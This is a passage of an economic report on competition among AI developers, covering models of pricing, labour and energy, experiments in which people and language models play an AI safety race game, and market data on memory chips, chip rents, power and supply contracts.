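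In Jackson and Kanik's model, a higher AI price always helps the workers who compete with AI, because firms can switch between AI and workers one unit at a time. When AI becomes more expensive, some jobs come back. In Athey and Scott Morton's main model, a firm that uses AI employs no unskilled workers, and a small price rise doesn't change that. Most real companies are probably somewhere in between. A 5% rise in the price of AI won't make a company reopen a call centre it has closed, but it might lead a company that is still deciding to keep its call centre open.

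Double harm is also less certain when the other sector needs skilled and unskilled workers in fairly fixed proportions. Higher AI fees shrink the AI-using sector, and some of its skilled workers move to the other sector, where they can raise the pay of unskilled workers.

This model leaves out compute costs, but its limit on fees suggests how they would affect what customers pay. If a new developer bids up the price of chips, developers that compete closely will have to pass on the extra cost, while a monopolist that already charges as much as its customers will bear has to absorb it. More competition would therefore expose customers more to rising chip prices, though they would normally still pay less than under a monopoly.

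### Two developers and their electricity

*Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) models how AI developers and renewable power affect each other. A government first decides how much renewable capacity to provide for AI. A developer then chooses a capability level x between 0 and 1, where 1 is the frontier. Its customers will pay θx^λ, and reaching x takes kx^(1+α) units of electricity. Renewable power is cheaper than fossil power but limited. Beyond that limit, the developer can buy any amount of fossil power at a fixed price.

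If customers' willingness to pay grows at least as fast as electricity use (λ ≥ 1 + α), the developer tends to go to the frontier even when much of its power comes from fossil fuels. If willingness to pay grows more slowly, the cost of power matters much more. For example, a developer whose customers will pay 10x and which needs x² units of electricity chooses x = 0.5 when power costs 10 per unit. When power costs 6.25 per unit, it chooses x = 0.8, and its electricity use rises from 0.25 to 0.64 units.

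With two developers, both choose a capability level first and a price afterwards. Each has a smaller share of the market, and its revenue may grow more slowly as it becomes more capable. Both effects make developers more sensitive to the cost of power. Gui and Dai's numerical experiments give different outcomes depending on the size of the market:

- In a small market, only one developer survives.
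- In a medium-sized market, at least one of the two runs entirely on renewable power, even when willingness to pay grows faster than electricity use.
- In a large market, margins stay high enough for both to build frontier models partly on fossil power.

In a scenario based on American data, the last outcome begins when frontier AI is worth about $170 billion to customers. Gui and Dai consider this plausible because American AI investment reached about $286 billion in 2025. Competition would therefore restrain fossil power use least where the AI industry is largest. But the evidence behind the scenarios is thin. The estimate of how fast willingness to pay grows uses only three annual observations per region, and other estimation methods can reverse the classification of China and the European Union, though not of the United States.

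The harm to outsiders in Gui and Dai's model is climate damage. More capable AI also reduces that damage, for example through better forecasts, by up to 15% in the calibrated scenarios. Because unit energy costs are fixed, the model can't show whether a second developer makes electricity more expensive for the first.

### Why the models disagree about concentration

Jackson and Kanik's single producer restricts its output, whereas Gui and Dai argue that a dominant developer has stronger incentives to expand its compute. The results differ partly because Gui and Dai's single developer collects everything that customers are willing to pay for greater capability, while Jackson and Kanik's producer has to cut its price on everything it sells in order to sell more. Another difference is that Gui and Dai study how capable the best AI model is, while Jackson and Kanik study how much AI the economy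 uses. A dominant company could plausibly build a more capable model than competing companies would and also sell less of it.

Jackson and Kanik agree with Athey and Scott Morton that, for a given technology, market power in the sale of AI leaves an economy with less to share and competition alone does not protect the workers AI displaces. Their firmest results concern a monopolist, so they are weaker evidence about an industry with five or more frontier developers. In the example above, going from one producer to two raises output by 3%, and a third adds another 1%.

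Neither model includes accidents, misuse or catastrophe, so extra AI counts as a pure gain. Including these harms can reverse the result. In the example, the third producer raises the amount of AI in use by 0.133 units and total output by 0.012. If each unit of AI causes external harm worth more than about 0.09, or roughly 30% of its price, the third producer lowers welfare even if it costs nothing to set up.

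### Entry, input prices and safety in one model

No published model appears to combine entry by a new developer, input prices that respond to that entry, and a risk of catastrophe. The table compares the three models above with the closest race models.

| Model | Number of AI producers | Input prices | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson and Kanik | One, or perfect competition | Pay responds to hiring | None |
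| Athey and Scott Morton | One, or competition | Wages respond in the importing country, but the supplier's own costs are left out | None |
| Gui and Dai | One or two | Fixed energy costs | Climate damage |
| Jensen and colleagues | Mostly two, with no entry | A compute price set from outside | Disaster |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Varies | None | Catastrophe |
| Gan | One to five | None | Catastrophe |

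Jensen and colleagues' model is probably the easiest to extend, because it already links the price of compute to safety. It would need separate supply curves for compute, engineers and safety staff, so that each new developer raised the prices and wages the others pay.

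## Experiments: how people and language models play AI race games

Experiments can test the assumption in race models that developers calculate which mix of speed and safety suits them best. In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* how pairs of paid volunteers played a simple AI race game. A month later, in *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues put language models in the same game and added versions with three to five companies.

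### The rules, and one race by hand

Two players each run a company, and in every round they choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a company one step forward and Unsafe moves it one and a half. The companies also earn units of a currency each round, with 100 units worth £2. They get 1 unit each if both choose Safe and 2 each if both choose Unsafe. If they choose differently, the Unsafe company gets 2.4 and the Safe one gets 0.6.

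The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and each later round, it has a 20% chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company in front at the end wins 100 units, or each company gets 50 if they are tied.

Unsafe choices can lead to a "setback" that wipes out everything the company earned in the race, but only if it won or tied for first. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the company chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

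The following five-round race is an invented example with a maximum risk of 60%.

| Round | A's choice | B's choice | A's income | B's income | A's steps so far | B's steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Safe | Safe | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 6.5 |

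B wins by half a step and has 108.4 units. It chose Unsafe in three of the five rounds, so it has a 36% chance of losing everything, and its average payoff is 69.4 units, or about £1.39. A chose Unsafe twice but keeps its 6.6 units, worth 13p, with no risk.

If B had chosen Safe in the last round, the race would have ended in a tie. B would have had 57 units and a 24% risk, or 43.3 units on average. Its last Unsafe choice therefore added 26 units to its average payoff. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, it would have added 13, because the prize is much larger than anything else in the game.

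Both companies still do better if both always choose Safe than if both always choose Unsafe, as long as the maximum risk is above about 13%. If both always choose Safe, each can expect 59 units. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect 61 units when the maximum risk is 10%, 27 when it is 60%, and 7 when it is 90%.

### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 finished. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on play. The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

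Before collecting data, the researchers registered their prediction that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. But players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, and the groups differed by about 0.03 standard deviations.

The researchers then added the 10% group, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more. This is weak evidence that risk matters, because the new group played months later and was 69% South African, compared with 23% for the 60% group. The differences between risk levels were no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for nationality, age, sex and risk attitude.

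Participants' attitudes to risk made no detectable difference either. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. Those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

The rival's last move was a better predictor of what a player would do next. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Some of this difference may not be a reaction to the rival, because two players who both tend to choose Unsafe will appear to copy each other if they happen to be paired. In a second analysis that gave each pair its own baseline, the odds ratio fell to about 1.3 and was just short of statistical significance.

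The evidence for the title's claim, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is thinner. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step further ahead went with odds of choosing Unsafe that were about a quarter lower, so players who were behind were more likely to choose it. That result is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if first-round choices are left out. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern was reversed, and each step further ahead went with odds of choosing Unsafe again that were about a fifth higher. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons in advance, and they caution against reading them as cause and effect.

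The rules give a player who is behind a reason to gamble. Losers earn only a few pence whatever they do, and they can't suffer a setback unless they catch up. This exemption can also make it worthwhile to lose on purpose. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and a rival always chooses Unsafe. A player who also always chooses Unsafe can expect 6.8 units. A player who chooses Safe once and Unsafe from then on stays half a step behind, never faces the risk, and can expect 16.6 units.

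Losing the race protects players from the catastrophe in the experiment, but in the race models a catastrophe hurts every developer. The experiment is therefore a reasonable test of how people treat a danger to their own company, such as a ruinous lawsuit, but a poor test of how they treat a danger to everyone.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had each of seven language models play 30 two-player races against a copy of itself. Although the paper's title refers to frontier models, five of the seven are small, cheap versions. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each group's decisions to find which piece of information best predicted the next choice.

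| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Best predictor of later choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the companies |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Level of risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Level of risk |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | Between 73% and 83% | Rival's last move |
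| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Level of risk |

Most of the models responded to risk more clearly than people did. Gemini-3-Flash chose Unsafe every time when the maximum risk was 10%, but only 54% of the time when it was 90%. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its choices were close to those that would earn two identical companies the most, since mutual caution earns more only when the risk is above 13%. This doesn't prove that the model worked out the strategy.

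People's play varied much more than any one model's. A program that grouped all the races by their first five rounds found eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three of them. GPT-5.4-nano came within two percentage points of the human average, yet about half of its races fitted none of the eleven patterns. A model that matches the human average may therefore still react differently from people when a rival speeds up.

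Gemini also stood out in an earlier tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, games in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Payne and Alloui-Cros reported the tournament in 2025. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) says that Gemini was ruthless towards cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models cooperated even when this hurt them badly, and Claude was flexible. The race results are consistent with this description of Gemini, but they fit OpenAI less well because its two small models differ by 37 percentage points.

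Wording can matter more than any of these differences. When Pham and colleagues changed the description of the company's executive from the most cautious of six types to the most daring, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's caution in this game therefore depends partly on how the researcher describes the job.

It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. The researchers quizzed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that is not among the seven compared with people. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and an expected payoff 17% of the time. Larger models would probably do better, but the study reports no such quiz for the seven.

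### From two companies to five

Only two models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, played the versions with more companies. Pham and colleagues ran 180 of these races, which produced 6,120 decisions.

| Companies | GPT-5-nano, Unsafe choices | GPT-5.4-nano, Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| Four | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Both models chose Unsafe most often with four companies, and neither became steadily less safe as the number of companies increased. There were ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

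GPT-5.4-nano's figures look high compared with its two-player races, in which it chose Unsafe about 55% of the time. The third company may not explain the difference, because the two-player races came from a separate set of runs. Adding a company also lowers what safe companies earn and lengthens the prompt, and a model might respond to either change as well as to the extra rival. In each round the companies share a fixed income of 4 units, and working safely costs each of them 1, so two safe companies earn 1 each, three earn 0.33, four earn nothing, and five lose 0.2.

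The link between a company's position and its choices depended on the prompt. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20% of decisions when it was leading or level with the leader, and in 33% when it was last, which fits the falling-behind account. When the prompt described a daring executive, leaders chose Unsafe more often (63%) than those in last place (50%). The researchers suspect that this reversal arises because choosing Unsafe makes a company move faster, so companies that often do so tend to end up in the lead, even if leading doesn't change how any company behaves.

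### Why the games say little about entry

The prediction that more developers lead to more speed has not been tested on people. Every participant in the human experiment faced exactly one rival. The experiment can therefore link a player's choices to the rival's moves, but it can't measure the effect of having a rival or of adding a second one.

No one enters the game late, either. Real newcomers usually start behind, and the human results hint that a newcomer that cuts corners to catch up could make established companies less careful too, if people copy a rival's Unsafe choices. To test this, an experimenter would have to assign the starting gap at random, since players in the existing game create the gap by their own choices.

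Players also don't buy anything. An Unsafe choice gives half a step more progress at no charge, however many companies choose it, so a newcomer can't make anyone else's progress slower or more expensive. The game therefore builds in the own-resources assumption. Because it has no prices, even a very large version of it would yield no information about them.

### Building a race with a market for compute

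An experimenter could add the missing market by giving each company some money and letting it buy compute every round. The company would divide its compute between speed and safety and keep any money it didn't spend. If players couldn't keep unspent money, they would bid all of it, and the price would reflect only how much they were given. Putting too little compute into safety would raise the risk of a disaster in which every company loses its earnings.

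Four versions would separate the effect of a dearer input from the effect of a new rival.

| Version | What changes for the two original companies |
|---|---|
| Two companies | Nothing (baseline) |
| Two companies, plus a computer-run buyer that isn't in the race | Compute costs more, but they have no new rival |
| Three companies, with enough extra compute to hold the price steady | They have a new rival, but compute costs the same |
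| Three companies, with the original supply | Compute costs more and they have a new rival |

Economists have built markets of this kind in the laboratory. In *An Experimental Examination of the Simultaneous Determination of Input Prices* (1990), linked markets for inputs and finished goods behaved roughly as competitive theory predicts, despite the complexity of the problem.

*Bertrand Oligopoly And Factors Markets With Scarcity And Price Controls* (Waldron and Allgrunn, 2012) describes a classroom game that is a closer model for the race. Three teams of graduate students set prices for their products while bidding for capital and labour in fixed supply. After six rounds, the researchers halved the supply of capital. In theory, its price should then have climbed from zero to 60 and absorbed all the firms' profits. It rose steadily for ten rounds but did not reach 60. One class isn't enough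 to establish how fast such prices usually adjust, but a race that may end after five rounds is probably too short for them to settle, and players would need practice in the market first.

Practice rounds could also reveal whether buyers hold back to keep the price down. If each unit is worth 10 to a player and supply follows the curve in the few-buyers example, holding back should bring the price to about 7.33 with two buyers and 8 with three. A price near 10 would mean the buyers are acting as price-takers, which could easily happen under the wrong trading rules. Martinelli, Wang and Zheng showed that two buyers and two sellers can be enough to produce competitive prices. The experiment would stay closer to the theory if players committed to quantities and a computer set the price from the supply curve.

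Players might also buy compute to keep it from their rivals. Godby (2002), in *Market Power in Laboratory Emission Permit Markets*, found that one dominant firm among several small ones repeatedly manipulated the market for pollution permits, which all the firms needed as an input. Carlén, in *Exclusionary Manipulation of Carbon Permit Markets*, tested the case in which a dominant firm buys extra permits to raise its rivals' costs. A race game in which one company starts with more money would show whether a leader hoards chips when a newcomer appears.

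People could also play the sellers. *When Do Large Buyers Pay Less?* reports that small changes in the sizes of buyers or the number of suppliers can create or remove discounts for large buyers. A version with one human seller and several buyers would match Nvidia's position more closely than a fixed supply curve does.

The experimenter would choose how elastic supply is, and could run the same four versions with a fixed supply, a rising supply curve and a flat supply curve. The results would show how people respond to each kind of market, but the real elasticities for chips and researchers would have to come from market data.

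Each version would need roughly 140 races to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a third of a standard deviation, the size of the gap between the 10% and 60% groups. With one kind of supply, that comes to about 1,400 people. Paying them at the human experiment's rates would cost less than £10,000, before any extra pay for a longer session.

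## Market data: chips, memory, cloud and power

In the third quarter of 2025, buyers worldwide spent $41.4 billion on DRAM, the working memory in servers, laptops and phones, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Maintains Top DRAM Market Share for Third Consecutive Quarter*. A year later they spent more than $192 billion, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), and most of the increase came from higher prices. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the type of DRAM that AI chips need, competes with ordinary DRAM for factory space. Data from the memory market allow a rough estimate of how much more real factories make when the price rises, which laboratory markets can't provide. The figures for chips, cloud capacity and power are less complete, and many of the contracts behind them are secret.

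### How few sellers there are

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared market concentration across the layers of the AI supply chain using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. A market with only one seller scores 10,000, and American competition agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized sellers that would produce the same score.

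| Layer | Leading share | Index | Equivalent number of equal sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model usage | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Most advanced lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

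Akimitsu calculates the index by squaring the market share of each seller named in a source and adding the squares. Sellers grouped as "other" count towards the size of the market but add nothing to the index, so each figure is a minimum. Leaving them out of the index makes little difference where one firm dominates. In packaging, TSMC's 90% share alone gives an index of 8,100, which would rise only to 8,200 if a single rival held the remaining 10%. Akimitsu gives no index for AI accelerators, but Nvidia's share of about 86% would by itself put that market near 7,400.

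The model usage figure is the least reliable because it comes from one day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes programmers' requests to many different models. It excludes people who use ChatGPT directly or buy from a developer. Chinese models with freely available weights accounted for about 66% of that traffic, probably far more than their share of the industry's revenue. The cloud figure covers all cloud services, including those unrelated to AI. The OECD gives the three largest providers 74% of the market in 2023, while Akimitsu gives them 63% for 2025, but the two sources may define the market differently.

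The memory figure covers only HBM. Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) lists shares of all DRAM sales: 39.4% for Samsung, 24.9% for SK Hynix, 23.3% for Micron and 9.5% for the Chinese maker CXMT. Those shares give a concentration index of about 2,810, down slightly from about 2,870 in the previous quarter, while sales rose by 59.5%. The index helps show how much sellers could gain by holding back output, but not whether their factories are full.

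### What the spending buys

The five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to the OECD, which cited a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. TrendForce, a chip market research firm, forecasts in *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) that the major cloud companies worldwide will raise their spending by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. It expects memory, including flash storage, to make up 47% of the total in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

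Those forecasts imply that cloud companies' spending on everything other than memory, including processors, buildings and cooling, would fall by about 9% in 2027 while their total budgets grew by half. If their total spending in 2025 is set at 100, it would reach 198 in 2026 and 297 in 2027, but the part not spent on memory would fall from 105 to 95 between those two years. A rising capital budget is therefore poor evidence of a matching rise in compute.

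The forecasts also count against Akimitsu's conclusion that the danger throughout the supply chain is losing access to inputs, whatever they cost. A rise in an input's price raises the cost of the product in proportion to the input's share of that cost. Akimitsu reasons from gallium, a metal that comes almost entirely from China and is a negligible part of the cost of a chip. But memory prices matter a great deal. If memory is 47% of what a cloud company spends, a 10% rise in memory prices adds nearly 5% to its bill.

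Until 2025, most of the extra money spent on computing bought more of it. The newsletter Import AI summarised a paper estimating that American spending on compute rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Spending grew by about 143% a year while computing capacity grew by more than 200% a year, so each unit of computing became cheaper despite sharply rising demand, partly because chip designs improved.

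Some of the chip supply for AI also came from capacity that had served other industries. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and could switch to AI designs. Supply could therefore grow with AI developers' demand as long as there was capacity left to take from other uses. One analyst quoted there expected AI to use most of the world's DRAM capacity in 2026 and 69% of it in 2027, which would leave much less to take.

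### Rents for AI chips

From January to October 2026, rents rose by 160% for Nvidia's H200 chip, 120% for the newer B200 and 35% for the older H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The figures come from Ornn Data, a data company, via Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. Nvidia told investors in November that customers renewing multi-year leases on chips of the H100's generation were paying up to twice the original rent, according to ITHome's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*.

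The level of chip rental prices is less certain than their direction. In mid-October, an index of transactions put an H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

Even the six-year-old A100 costs more to rent than it did in January. Nvidia no longer makes A100s, so higher rents can't bring more of them onto the market, and the increase must come from demand. Higher memory prices may account for some of that demand, because they make new machines more expensive and old ones more attractive.

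American export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, which raises their price there. The Financial Times, as cited by ITHome, reported that a B300 system that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere was selling in China for 18.5 million yuan, about 4.6 times as much. Stronger Chinese demand alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because without the controls traders would ship machines to China until it closed.

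### How little memory supply responds

The table gives world DRAM sales by quarter. The figures for the first two quarters of 2026 are worked out from growth rates.

| Quarter | DRAM sales | Change on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $41.4 billion | +31% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $53.6 billion | +29% |
| First quarter of 2026 | about $97 billion | +81% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | about $155 billion | +60% |
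| Third quarter of 2026 | $192.6 billion | +25% |

Sales rose 4.7-fold in a year. Even if shipments grew by a fifth, which is a guess, the average price almost quadrupled.

Samsung's figures for the fourth quarter of 2025 give a rough estimate of how elastic its supply was. Its average price rose by about 40% and its revenue by 43%, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*, so it shipped only about 2% more memory. If the higher price caused all of that increase, the elasticity of supply within the quarter was about 0.05, a tenth of the bottom of the range that Azar and Marinescu reported for labour. The true elasticity could be higher, because Samsung was also selling more of its expensive products, so the price of a given chip rose by less than 40%. It could also be lower, because some of the extra shipments would probably have happened without the price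 rise.

ITHome's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* puts the rise in DRAM contract prices at about 80% for the second quarter of 2026 and 40% for the third. These figures can't be averages for all buyers unless shipments fell, because total sales rose by only 60% and 25%. They may describe new contracts for particular products.

A price rise suggests stronger demand if buyers get more of the product, and reduced supply if they get less. Server memory prices seem to have risen because demand grew while factories could barely increase output. The supply of older memory shrank because Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron were moving to newer processes. Nanya and Winbond, two smaller makers of older chips, raised their sales by 68% and 76% in the second quarter of 2026 by serving customers the big three no longer could. Companies that need older chips for their products face limited supply,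 in large part because the big three could earn more from cloud companies.

HBM adds to the shortage of ordinary DRAM. TrendForce's *Server DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026) reports that makers give HBM priority, that stocks of ordinary DRAM are at historic lows and that buyers are stockpiling. Analysts at Counterpoint Research, quoted by GamesBeat, found that HBM's average price fell while ordinary DRAM was becoming more expensive, because the older generation of HBM was losing value and the next one was late. They expected HBM prices to rise too the next year.

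Supply looks much more elastic over several years. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) reports that all three large makers are opening new factories, but forecasts that the shortage will deepen in 2027. In TrendForce's main forecast, reported in UDN's *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下*, prices level off in the second half of 2027 and fall from the first quarter of 2028. If data-centre companies cut back or American export rules tighten further, TrendForce expects the fall to start a quarter earlier. On either forecast, the shortage lasts about two years.

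Buyers can also use less memory in each chip. Nvidia is reportedly considering memory stacks with 8 layers instead of 12 for its Rubin Ultra chip. Each chip would have a third less memory, so the same supply would be enough for 50% more chips.

Most of the memory that a newcomer got by ordering servers in 2026 would therefore otherwise have gone to other buyers, as the fixed-pool assumption implies. But phones and laptops use memory from the same pool, so much of the loss fell outside the AI industry. If AI's share of DRAM does reach 69%, more of the loss will fall on other AI developers.

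### OpenAI's agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix

In October 2025, OpenAI announced partnerships with Samsung and SK Hynix, the two largest memory makers, for Stargate, the data-centre programme it is developing with Oracle and SoftBank. According to OpenAI's *Samsung and SK join Stargate*, the two companies intended to expand their output of advanced memory and were aiming to start 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. That target is about 43% of world capacity, which Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40 percent of global DRAM* put at 2.07 million wafers a month. DIGITIMES cited estimates that the two companies could together make 1.1 to 1.15 million a month, so OpenAI would need about four fifths of their combined output.

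OpenAI probably didn't order anything like this much DRAM. TrendForce's *OpenAI’s Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output* (2025) describes the agreements as preliminary, and OpenAI itself described a production target. The reported value of the deals is also too low for that many wafers. IEEE ComSoc reported an estimate of more than 100 trillion won, or $71.3 billion, over four years. That is about $18 billion a year, or 11% of what the world was spending on DRAM when OpenAI announced the deals. At late-2026 prices, the same sum would buy only about 2% of the world's DRAM.

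Prices rose after the announcement. In late November, TrendForce (2025) forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise by 45 to 50% in the fourth quarter. But DRAM sales had already grown by 31% in the quarter before the announcement, and they grew by 29% in the quarter after it. The source of the growth changed, though. Samsung and SK Hynix both shipped much more memory in the third quarter, whereas Samsung's growth in the fourth came almost entirely from higher prices. This change is equally consistent with OpenAI having set off a rush to buy memory and with factories reaching capacity just as everyone's orders were growing.

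TrendForce blamed the second of these. According to its account, relayed in Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026), cloud companies wanted many more kinds of memory because they had begun to expand their general-purpose servers as well as their AI servers. One reason, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026), is that AI systems that carry out long tasks need more ordinary processors, which use ordinary DRAM. Server designs are moving from about one ordinary processor for every four AI chips towards one for each.

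A rough calculation, not taken from a published study, suggests how much one buyer could have raised the price. If the elasticity of supply is 0.1 and buyers cut their purchases by 0.4% when the price rises by 1%, the price rises with the square of demand. An extra 11% of demand would raise it by about 23%, and an extra 43% would roughly double it. Demand would have to double for the price to quadruple. So even if OpenAI had wanted all 900,000 wafers at once, which it did not, its demand would explain only part of the rise.

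The announcement could still have raised prices by making other buyers fear a shortage. A phone maker that reads that one customer wants 40% of the world's memory may well order early, and many such orders would raise the price before OpenAI receives any wafers. Daily prices from the week of the announcement might show this effect, especially if prices rose less for memory that OpenAI had no use for. No published study appears to have made that comparison. On the available evidence, OpenAI probably added to a price rise that was already under way, but nobody has measured by how much.

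### How much buying power that implies

In the few-buyers model, a buyer's markdown, as a fraction of the price, equals its market share divided by the elasticity of supply. The table applies this formula to two possible values for OpenAI's share of the memory market. The calculation is illustrative and does not come from a published study.

The rule assumes that other buyers' purchases stay the same when OpenAI buys more. In practice, laptop and phone makers buy less as the price rises, which frees some memory for OpenAI. If those buyers are price-takers with a demand elasticity of 0.4, the rule becomes

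markdown = share ÷ [supply elasticity + 0.4 × (1 − share)]

| Elasticity of supply | 11% share, others' purchases fixed | 11% share, others cut back | 43% share, others' purchases fixed | 43% share, others cut back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 110% | 24% | 430% | 131% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 13% | 86% | 59% |
| 1 | 11% | 8% | 43% | 35% |
| 5 | 2% | 2% | 9% | 8% |

When supply is nearly fixed, the other buyers' response matters more than the factories' response. If OpenAI has an 11% share and the supply elasticity is 0.1, accounting for the other buyers cuts the markdown from 110% to 24%. Once supply has had a few years to grow, the same share gives OpenAI very little power over prices.

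These figures are upper bounds because they assume that a large buyer orders less to keep the price down. Large buyers were doing the opposite. TrendForce described cloud companies as willing to pay more to secure supply, which forced everyone else to pay more too. A company that fears its data centres will sit idle for lack of memory has little reason to order less to save a few percent. The rule also treats sellers as price-takers, but three firms hold nearly 90% of the market and can influence prices.

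### Power and the wait for a connection

Developers are small buyers in the national electricity market. A one-gigawatt data centre running all year uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours, or 0.2% of what American power plants generated in 2025. All American data centres together used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023, and Akimitsu cites projections of 6.7 to 12% for 2028. Even OpenAI has little influence on national electricity prices, though it clearly can affect prices in a rural county with one substation.

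Connections to the grid are scarcer than electricity. A typical new American power plant waits about five years for a connection, up from less than two years in 2008, and a new transmission line can take four to eight years to build. The five-year figure, which Akimitsu takes from a 2024 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, is a little old and describes power plants, not data centres. About 2,600 gigawatts of proposed capacity was in the queue, though many of those projects will never go ahead.

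Developers have to queue for power, so the scarcity lengthens waits without showing up in the electricity price. Most of the total cost of owning a data centre is hardware, and electricity is a small part. A developer can therefore afford to pay far more for power if that gets its chips running a year sooner, which may be why the owners of the Monarch campus plan to burn gas on site. A newcomer to the queue also delays whoever is behind it, and this delay isn't reflected in any price.

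### Contracts, prepayment, shares and home-made chips

Large buyers get better terms mainly through long contracts. Several American cloud companies have signed multi-year agreements that limit how much memory makers can raise prices, according to TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026). By the fourth quarter of 2026, such limits covered nearly half of all purchases, according to UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*. Other buyers, including any new developer without a contract, then face larger increases. If prices were fixed for half of all purchases and the average price rose by 15%, prices for the other half would have to rise by 30%.

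Long agreements protect buyers from rising prices only for a time. SK Hynix signed such agreements earlier than its rivals, and TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026) attributes its slow price growth to them. But in the third quarter of 2026, its average price rose faster than either large rival's because it charged cloud companies much more. Some customers renting chips also had to pay twice their old rent when they renewed their leases.

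Longer leases sometimes have lower monthly rents. In October 2026, a provider in eastern China quoted 84,000 yuan a month for a five-year lease on H100 machines, compared with 87,000 yuan quoted elsewhere for one year, according to SMM's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. Either the owners will accept lower rent for certainty, or they expect rents to fall.

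Customers can increase supply by paying in advance or guaranteeing a minimum payment. A memory factory takes years to build, and the boom may be over by the time it opens. These arrangements shift some of that risk from the factory's owner to the customer, who will overpay if prices fall in 2028, as TrendForce expects. Anthropic has such arrangements with Google and Amazon.

The contracts in Anthropic's prospectus total roughly $800 billion over many years, more than the $660 billion the OECD forecast for a single year of capital spending by the five largest American technology firms. Outsiders cannot tell whether the contracts affected the price of compute, because their prices are mostly secret and compute rents were rising for everybody. Without that capacity in the spring of 2026, Anthropic was tightening usage limits and suffering frequent outages, according to Second Thoughts, while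 OpenAI had by one estimate contracted for twice as much future capacity. Anthropic then took over the Colossus 1 data centre from xAI, which gave it more compute but did not add to the world's supply.

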